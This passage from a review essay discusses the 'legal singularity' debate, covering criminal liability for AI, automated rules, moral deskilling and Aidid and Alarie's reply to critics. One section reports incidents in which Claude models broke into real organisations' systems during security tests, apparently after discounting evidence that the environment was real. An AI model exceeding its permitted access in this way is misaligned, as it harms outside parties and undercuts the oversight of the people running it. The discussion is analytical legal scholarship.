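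The comparison with companies fails for Hard AI Crimes, where Abbott and Sarch most need it. A court can attribute the mental states of a company's people to the company, but in these cases no person has a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch therefore sketch a way of finding intention in the program's own behaviour. A self-driving car might count as intending to hit a pedestrian if it monitored the pedestrian's position and kept adjusting its course to make a collision more likely. They think courts could apply such a test in principle, though only with expensive expert evidence.

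Punishing AI might also do some good. Destroying one program would not deter others, but it would cost the owner money and so give developers a reason to take care. Victims might feel that the state had taken their injury seriously. Abbott and Sarch still decide against it, partly because a court would need to treat the program as a legal person before convicting it. They fear "rights creep", in which a legal person that starts with few rights gradually gains more. They give the example of American companies. The Supreme Court upheld companies' right to spend money on political speech in 2010 and recognised a company's religious objections in 2014.

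The history of companies is a weaker guide to AI than it looks. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), the majority reasoned that protecting the company's religious exercise protected the people who owned and controlled it. A program has no members whose beliefs a court could protect in this way. Abbott and Sarch themselves say that a program's legal personality could consist only of duties. Their other worry, that putting programs on trial would encourage people to think of them as human, does not depend on that history and seems more serious.

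They prefer new offences for people, such as negligently designing, testing or operating an AI system. They admit that these would do little about Hard AI Crime, where by definition nobody was culpable. So they also propose that every system should have a "Responsible Person", which could be a company, with a legal duty to supervise the system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if there is neither. The Responsible Person would commit a crime by neglecting this duty, but merely owning a system that did harm would not be a crime.

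But if Harvard's supplier supervised the shopping program properly and students still died, nobody would have committed an offence. The law could punish the supplier regardless of fault, but Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about punishing blameless people. They suggest civil liability instead, or a compensation fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on vaccines. They are probably right to go no further, since bereaved families need the money whether or not anyone deserves a conviction.

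### The 2026 break-ins

In 2019 Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crimes. Four incidents now test their definition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and later found the fourth in records that the search had missed.

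Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026) excerpts a report in The Register that described the fourth incident as something that would be a crime if a person had done it. Whether it would be a crime depends on what the person believed. A human tester who honestly thought the network was fake would lack the intention that hacking offences usually require. But Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A person who did that would look more reckless than mistaken, and whether recklessness is enough depends on the offence.

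The causes of the break-ins are fairly easy to trace. TechSpot reported a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, and Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The companies involved are known and the records survive, so a court could trace the people who contributed. The incidents could be Hard AI Crimes only if each person's mistake was too slight to punish.

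That depends on what people could have foreseen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. A company that knows its model may behave this way has more reason to check that a test is cut off from the internet. This does not show that any individual was criminally negligent. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

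Under the Responsible Person rule, a court could avoid asking whether Claude had a guilty mind. Anthropic would be the Responsible Person for all the models involved, because it supplies most of them commercially and owns the internal research model. The court would ask whether Anthropic had supervised the tests properly, and could ask the same about the partner under the proposed offence of negligent testing. Destroying the models would mostly punish customers who had nothing to do with the break-ins.

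### Power and democratic debate

In chapter 5, Jennifer Cobbe asks who would benefit from a more efficient legal system. She argues that law both reflects and shapes society, and that it has mostly protected wealth and established interests. Software also reflects the aims of the people who design and use it. Those who promote legal AI describe law as slow, costly and unpredictable, and so treat its failings as problems of efficiency. Cobbe concludes, in a passage Knight quotes, that without deeper reform, the legal singularity is mainly about "making the law better at entrenching market-oriented logics".

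Suppose a debt collector uses software to file ten thousand claims in the time it once took to file a hundred. Many debtors never respond, so the collector wins by default, even in some cases that a lawyer could have defeated. The courts handle more cases at a lower cost, but poor people end up worse off. Researchers could test this by comparing the results of debt and eviction cases before and after such software spreads. Cobbe's prediction would be wrong if debtors used free chatbots to answer the claims and began to win more often, which is quite possible now that so many people can use them.

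Cobbe's claim about the whole history of law is harder to test. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled against Uber, holding that its drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage. She could call this an exception or a concession that keeps the wider system stable. But if every victory for the weak is treated as a concession, no evidence could count against the theory. Her narrower point, that efficiency helps whoever is already best placed to use the courts, doesn't depend on this broader claim.

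In chapter 4, John Morison raises a similar worry about politics. He describes "algorithmic governmentality", a form of rule in which governments collect data on nearly everything people do and use it to infer what they want. He discusses the surveillance of people's health during the Covid-19 pandemic and the disappointing record of online public consultations. As Deakin and Markou report, Morison fears that consultation will seem redundant once preferences can be "measured directly without the need for an intermediary political process".

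A council might use phone data to see where people travel, and cancel a bus that hardly anyone takes. The data would not show who would take the bus if it ran later in the evening, or whether residents who drive think the town should provide a bus for those who can't. People often form views of that kind only when they have to argue about them, so there may be no settled preference for the council to measure.

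Morison's argument would gain support if governments that adopted such systems held fewer consultations or ignored more of the results. It would also be stronger if people regularly changed their minds after debating an issue, because earlier measurements would miss their later views. An example from Taiwan counts against his argument. In 2015 its government used a program called Polis to map public opinion on how to regulate Uber and took the results into talks with those affected, which gave people more to debate.

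### Technology that replaces rules

Roger Brownsword thinks the debate about robot judges has the wrong focus. Most people never go before a judge, but rules guide what they do every day, and in chapter 6 he argues that technology is taking over this role much faster than it is taking over the courts. A speed limit sets out what drivers ought to do, and someone rushing an injured child to hospital can break it and explain later, but a car that cannot exceed the limit leaves the driver no choice. This goes further than Hildebrandt's code-driven law, because the car's maker may restrict the driver without writing any legal norm.

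COHUBICOL's *Normative shortcuts and the hermeneutic singularity* explains the problem using the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's four influences on behaviour: social norms, markets, law, and the design of things, including software. Design can control people as firmly as law does, without law's public and democratic character. Brownsword proposes setting standards of legality for the technology itself. Lawyers traditionally ask whether a decision fits general legal principles. He wants regulators also to keep asking whether each technical control fits their basic responsibilities, including protecting what he calls the "global commons", and he thinks they will need new institutions to do this.

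He is right about where the danger lies if technical controls stop far more people from doing things than courts do, and people stopped by mistake have nowhere to complain. But legislators may be more cautious than he expects. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a system that warns or slows a speeding driver, and the driver can override it. If such overrides remain normal, the technology will work more as a strong reminder of the rule than as a replacement for it.

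### Leaving moral choices to machines

In chapter 7, Sylvie Delacroix argues that people need to keep changing their moral views, and that automation could make them worse at it. Law already carries some of this risk, because it gives people simplified guidance and can discourage them from questioning it. Machine learning adds to the risk because it learns from the past. Delacroix considers inverse reinforcement learning as a possible solution. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers set a score for each outcome, and the program learns how to behave from those scores. In the inverse version, the program infers from people's behaviour what scores they seem to be using.

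In a hypothetical care home, a resident with dementia often asks where her husband is, though he died years ago. Staff can tell her the truth or gently change the subject, and they change the subject 80 times in 100. A common method of inferring values from choices assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option they value more. It then runs the formula from the *Hall v Lorimer* example backwards, from a probability to a score. The natural logarithm of 80/20 is about 1.39, so a program using this method gives changing the subject a value 1.39 higher than telling the truth. If staff later become more candid and change the subject only 60 times in 100, the program's values shift with theirs and the gap falls to about 0.41.

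This appears to answer the complaint that machines can only repeat the past, but it leaves two problems. First, the program can't easily distinguish what staff value from what they do out of habit, and staff may change the subject only because they are in a hurry. Second, once the program answers the resident itself, staff no longer face the choice, so it has little new behaviour to learn from and the gap may stay at 1.39. Delacroix is more concerned about what happens to the staff. "Without regular exercise, our moral muscles will just wither away," she writes, and people will lose the ability to imagine better ways of living together.

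She does not think people can protect themselves just by staying alert, because habit also shapes what they notice. She prefers systems designed to keep their users involved, as in interactive machine learning, where people correct and guide a program as it learns. The care home's program might return every fifth case to staff, who would decide it themselves and explain their choice.

Some evidence suggests that people lose other skills in this way. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22% after they had got used to it. But the study tested doctors' ability to spot growths, not their moral judgment, and did not assign them to use AI at random. A better test of Delacroix's argument would follow care homes with and without the program for several years, then present staff with a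 new dilemma. If staff in the homes with the program were slower to question the usual practice, she would be right to worry. If that happened only where the program never returned cases to staff, better design would be enough to prevent it.

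## What reviewers and opponents said

The book's reviewers mostly shared its doubts about the legal singularity. Alarie gave the fullest reply, in a book he wrote with a colleague in 2023.

Tim Knight, a librarian at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, reviewed the collection for the *Canadian Law Library Review* in 2021. He praised every chapter as well written and well researched, and welcomed the book as a reality check. He recommended the chapter on mental capacity to readers with time for only one, for its overview of the difficulties of using AI to assess capacity. He also remarked, a year before ChatGPT was released, that public excitement about AI seemed to have died down since AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

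Keenan (2022), of Birkbeck in London, divided the chapters into two groups in *Review of Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou (eds), 'Is Law Computable'*. One group covers the theoretical question of whether AI can simulate or replace legal reasoning, and the other covers practical problems that data-driven technology already causes the legal system. This division is useful, but it omits the question, raised in much of the book, of whether machines should decide even if they can. Markou and Hands, for example, would exclude machines from capacity decisions however well they performed.

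### Is legal knowledge going backwards?

Geoffrey Samuel, an emeritus professor at Kent Law School, wrote a 32-page review of the book in the spring 2023 issue of *Amicus Curiae*. He asks whether research on AI and law is making legal knowledge regress. He draws on Robert Blanché, a French philosopher of science, who thought that every science first describes things, then generalises from cases, then deduces, and finally sets out axioms. Samuel finds the same stages in Roman law. The early Twelve Tables were descriptive, the classical jurists reasoned from cases, and later scholars deduced and then looked for axioms, which ended up in Europe's civil codes. In the twentieth century many lawyers went beyond this and asked what law does in society. A machine that deduces answers from axioms would take them back a stage, and Samuel regrets that the book never properly examines this.

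The charge applies better to the old expert systems than to Alarie. Those systems were written by hand and worked by deduction from rules. Samuel wrongly attributes that method to the "original machine-learning projects", which came later. A program trained on old worker-status cases generalises from cases, much as the Roman jurists did. Samuel also relies heavily on the book's contributors for his account of the legal singularity, and lists nothing by Alarie in his references.

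Samuel makes a stronger point when he complains that the book ignores metaphor and analogy, which fill the English law reports. His example is Mummery's remark in *Hall v Lorimer* about painting a picture. Samuel thinks that chapter 2, which deals with this kind of case, ends by begging the question. Markou and Deakin say there that machine learning would have to translate legal categories into mathematical functions, and then conclude that algorithms cannot completely capture those categories. The chapter gives readers who are not already sceptical no reason to accept that conclusion.

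Language models have since made that conclusion harder to defend, because they turn words into long lists of numbers and can still follow a metaphor or suggest an analogy with an earlier case. The chapter also argues that courts create the right answers that anyone would use to check a program. Samuel does not discuss this argument, which is better because it does not depend on what numbers can represent.

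### One death, two killers

Samuel also faults the contributors for taking little interest in the methods of the social sciences, and he uses a Roman puzzle to show why these methods matter. Under the statute *lex Aquilia*, anyone who unlawfully killed another person's slave had to pay the owner the slave's highest value in the previous year. In the puzzle, one man mortally wounds a slave, and a second man strikes and kills the slave before he dies of the first wound.

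The jurist Ulpian treated the two blows separately and held the first man liable only for wounding, because the slave died of a different wound. Julian treated the blows as a single episode and asked what result the law ought to produce. He held both men liable for killing, because he thought it absurd to let either escape. He compared them to thieves who together carry off a beam that none of them could lift alone. Under strict logic, no thief would be liable, since none carried the beam away alone, but the law held them all liable.

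Ulpian and Julian approached the same statute and facts differently, so anyone who programs a judge must choose one approach or include both. Samuel considers a panel of programs, each with a different approach, but thinks this would undermine the idea of a legal singularity. A majority vote would restore a single answer, as it does in a human supreme court, but it would not show that the majority had read the statute better.

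### Translating law makes new law

A designer must also decide whether a machine should reason as judges do or as they ought to. A program that copied the judges in Posner and Saran's experiment would have followed precedent less closely than GPT-4o did.

Samuel finds the book ambiguous on this, but he misattributes part of his evidence. He quotes a definition from page 27, of a complete legal system "overseen by a superhuman intelligence", as the editors' own, when it comes from their summary of Thampapillai's chapter. Deakin and Markou give their own account on page 18, where they quote Alarie's forecast that agreed facts will lead to clear legal consequences. Samuel's complaint still holds, because their account leaves unclear whether the consequences would be the ones courts reach now or better ones.

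Samuel's most useful argument is that translating law into code produces a different law, even if nobody notices. He compares programmers with the French jurist Jean Domat, who complained in 1689 that Roman law took long and painful study. Its main source, the *Digest*, consisted largely of problem cases in no systematic order. Domat rearranged the material into a system of principles, footnoted the Roman authority for each, and insisted that he had not abridged it. Robert Pothier did something similar in the next century. Students found the new versions easier, but according to the legal historian James Gordley, whom Samuel cites, they learned the law of Domat and Pothier rather than that of the Roman jurists.

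If a statute requires landlords to carry out repairs within a reasonable time, and a programmer writes this as 14 days, a landlord who leaves a family without heating for 13 days in January now complies. The programmer could cite a court decision for the figure, as Domat could cite the *Digest*, but would still have changed the tenants' rights.

This does not make every translation wrong. The drafters of the French Civil Code of 1804 borrowed heavily from Domat and Pothier, but the state enacted their text openly, and everyone knew it was new. Nobody enacted the 14 days, so Samuel's argument is strongest against software that officials present as a neutral version of existing law. He credits Hildebrandt and Bennett Moses with coming close to the same point.

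### A "doomed mission"

Samuel praises three contributors in particular. He calls Cobbe's chapter one of the most interesting in the collection, and he lists four English disputes between commercial interests and consumers in support of her view that law protects wealth. In one, *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. Samuel says only that Cobbe may have a point, and four cases chosen because they fit her view cannot confirm a claim about law as a whole.

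He values Hildebrandt's explanation of how law expressed in ordinary language adapts to new circumstances. He also builds on Delacroix's warning about withering moral muscles, adding that an authoritarian government might welcome a legal system that discouraged people from imagining better ways to live.

Samuel nevertheless thinks the contributors are "in one respect at least, on a doomed mission". He expects legal robots to do much of the work of lawyers and judges by the end of the century, if not before, and to write judgments indistinguishable from human ones. His prediction about written judgments was cautious, since language models can already draft passable ones. He thinks the book's great strength is that future jurists will not be able to claim that nobody warned them.

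### Alarie and Aidid reply

Alarie's 2016 article, about a dozen pages long, angered some readers. Alarie recalls in EY's podcast *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024), recorded in July 2023, that the criticism led him to write a longer defence with Abdi Aidid, who also teaches law at Toronto. Aidid and Alarie argue in *The Legal Singularity* (2023) that legal prediction could transform how people interpret, apply and deliver the law. Lawrence Lessig, whose account of control by software helps to explain Brownsword's worry, endorsed the book.

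On the EY podcast, Aidid says he and Alarie want law to be knowable, not simple, because a complex economy needs complex law. He expects a program to predict rulings on worker status and the lawyer to add knowledge of the client. He adds that small legal aid organisations often cannot afford the texts they need. This programme is more modest than replacing judges. It is also commercial, since Alarie is chief executive of Blue J, which sells such software.

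The fifth chapter of Aidid and Alarie's *The Legal Singularity* answers the critics. Markou describes it in detail in his 2026 working paper, but he co-edited the collection and is one of the critics the chapter targets. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)* summarises it from Aidid and Alarie's side, in a post that also advertises a tax chatbot. The two accounts agree on the outline. Aidid and Alarie place Pasquale, Hildebrandt, Cobbe, and Deakin and Markou among critics who think that computation misses something in legal reasoning, and Weber among those who think that computation threatens the rule of law.

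According to Markou, they accuse the first group of defending complexity for its own sake, with lawyers and judges as an elite who decipher it for everyone else. They also object to Deakin and Markou's description of legal reasoning as experimentation, because it puts a litigant's "life, liberty or property" at risk. This objection has some force, since Ian Lorimer had to win in two courts before he could be sure how to pay his tax. A good prediction might have spared him some worry, but it would have been least reliable for the first person to work in a new way, because there would have been no similar cases to learn from.

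They argue next that human judging already produces predictable injustice. They cite studies of worker-status decisions in American federal courts which, on their reading, show that women and people of colour fare worse. But if past decisions are unjust, a program that predicts them accurately will repeat the injustice if it replaces the judge. The program could still help by exposing the pattern. Aidid and Alarie say elsewhere in the book that society should correct such problems at their source rather than by adjusting the data. That is a reasonable policy for a research tool, but it would be a poor one for a machine that decides cases, because the machine would repeat the injustice until society corrected it.

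Their third reply is that computational law, like ordinary legal reasoning, works from established rules and established facts. Ulpian and Julian also worked from the same rules and facts, but they disagreed about who had killed the slave.

Weber wants law to be predictable and to apply to everyone alike. They answer that most people cannot find out what the law is now, and that the law already treats people differently. The first answer is strong. The second is weaker, because although a surgeon owes a patient more care than a passer-by would, every other surgeon is under the same rule and can object to it, whereas a rule written for one person applies to nobody else who might object.

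### What 90% accuracy would prove

According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie report accuracy above 90% for models of the economic substance doctrine as evidence that prediction works. Under this American tax doctrine, courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose or effect apart from saving tax.

The figure means little without a baseline. Suppose the tax authority wins 80 of every 100 such cases. A program that always predicts a win for the authority would be right 80% of the time, so a program that reached 90% would cut the errors from 20 to 10. That would be valuable to a tax adviser, but one taxpayer in ten would still get the wrong answer, which is far from the practical elimination of legal uncertainty.

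*Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?* (Alschner, 2023), a largely favourable review of Aidid and Alarie's book in the *Ottawa Law Review*, makes this objection in general terms. Wolfgang Alschner, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, distinguishes "soft" predictability, a best guess about what a court will do, from "hard" predictability, where the law is fully specified and therefore certain. He argues that the legal singularity needs hard predictability, but machine learning supplies only the soft kind, which lawyers already provide. Programs with handwritten rules can give certainty, but they often cannot capture messy law, and Aidid and Alarie say little about them.

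A government could turn a program's prediction into law by declaring it binding. That would remove the uncertainty, but only by replacing the old law with a new one, much as Domat did. Alarie's two trends, more data and better inference, would not have removed the uncertainty by themselves.

Alschner was also surprised that a book published in 2023 contained so little about large language models, which he expected to do more than anything before them to help ordinary people understand the law. He thought none of his criticisms refuted the book's main argument. This one strengthens the half about wider access, which no longer depends on the singularity because people can get useful legal answers from a language model without anyone completing the law first.

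### Markou's answer

Markou replied in June 2026 that Aidid and Alarie had misread him. They put his and Deakin's chapters under a heading about law's "unquantifiable essence", but he says the argument was about how law renews itself, and that using the same rules and facts does not reproduce that process.

He is right about the argument over ground truth. But Markou and Deakin also wrote that algorithms could not completely capture legal concepts, so Aidid and Alarie had some excuse. In their introduction, the editors had accused legal software firms of assuming that law has a pure essence, so each side has now accused the other of believing in one.

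Markou calls the legal singularity "engineered autopoiesis", meaning a system that keeps the vocabulary of law while software takes over renewing it. The discretion that officials and judges appear to lose moves to whoever chooses the data, sets the thresholds and handles the exceptions.

Aidid and Alarie imagine speed limits that vary with the traffic and the driver's experience. A system might set a limit of 43 mph for a new driver in the rain and fine her the moment she reached 44. There would still be a rule, a fact and a penalty, but she would have no chance to explain herself before the fine, and a court hearing her appeal might find it hard to examine why the system set the limit at 43. Markou adds, following Luhmann, that people keep a legal rule when someone breaks it but correct a forecast that turns out wrong. A system that learned from drivers' behaviour might raise the limit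 because so many of them broke it.

His remedy is to preserve what he calls structured friction: time to object, reasons that people can challenge, and a gap between detecting a breach and punishing it. He also wants a "right to a second system", so that an appeal does not simply run the same model again. These are sensible safeguards for automated decisions, but he does not say how much delay is enough. The length matters because a month gives people time to prepare an appeal, while a year in a queue mostly helps whoever can most easily wait.

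He goes further and says that the result would no longer be law. He accepts that its decisions could be legally valid, so this claim depends on Luhmann's account of what law is. A reader who rejects that account can ignore the claim, and the safeguards do not depend on it.

### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Markou concedes that courts are slow and expensive, and that this most harms the people least able to bear it. But he argues that access to the new systems would be even less equal, because officials and suppliers would decide their design through contracts and technical meetings closed to the public. He also fears that software would fail people whose lives are poorly documented.

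Markou's answer addresses only part of Aidid and Alarie's point. A say in how the government buys software is of little use to a tenant who wants to know whether an eviction notice is valid. None of Markou's six design principles would make a lawyer cheaper, and he admits that independent review would cost more than an internal appeal. His answer is much better for cases where the software makes the decision.

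Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Markou cites, shows both needs. Between 2015 and 2019 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and demanded benefits back if the average did not match the income they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when she truthfully reported no income.

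Members of an administrative tribunal ruled as early as 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government kept demanding payment. With affordable, reliable legal advice that drew on those rulings, thousands of people could have learned that they should not pay, which supports Aidid and Alarie's argument. But advice to individuals would not have stopped the demands. Stopping them required a challenge to the averaging itself, and the government abandoned averaging only in 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court.
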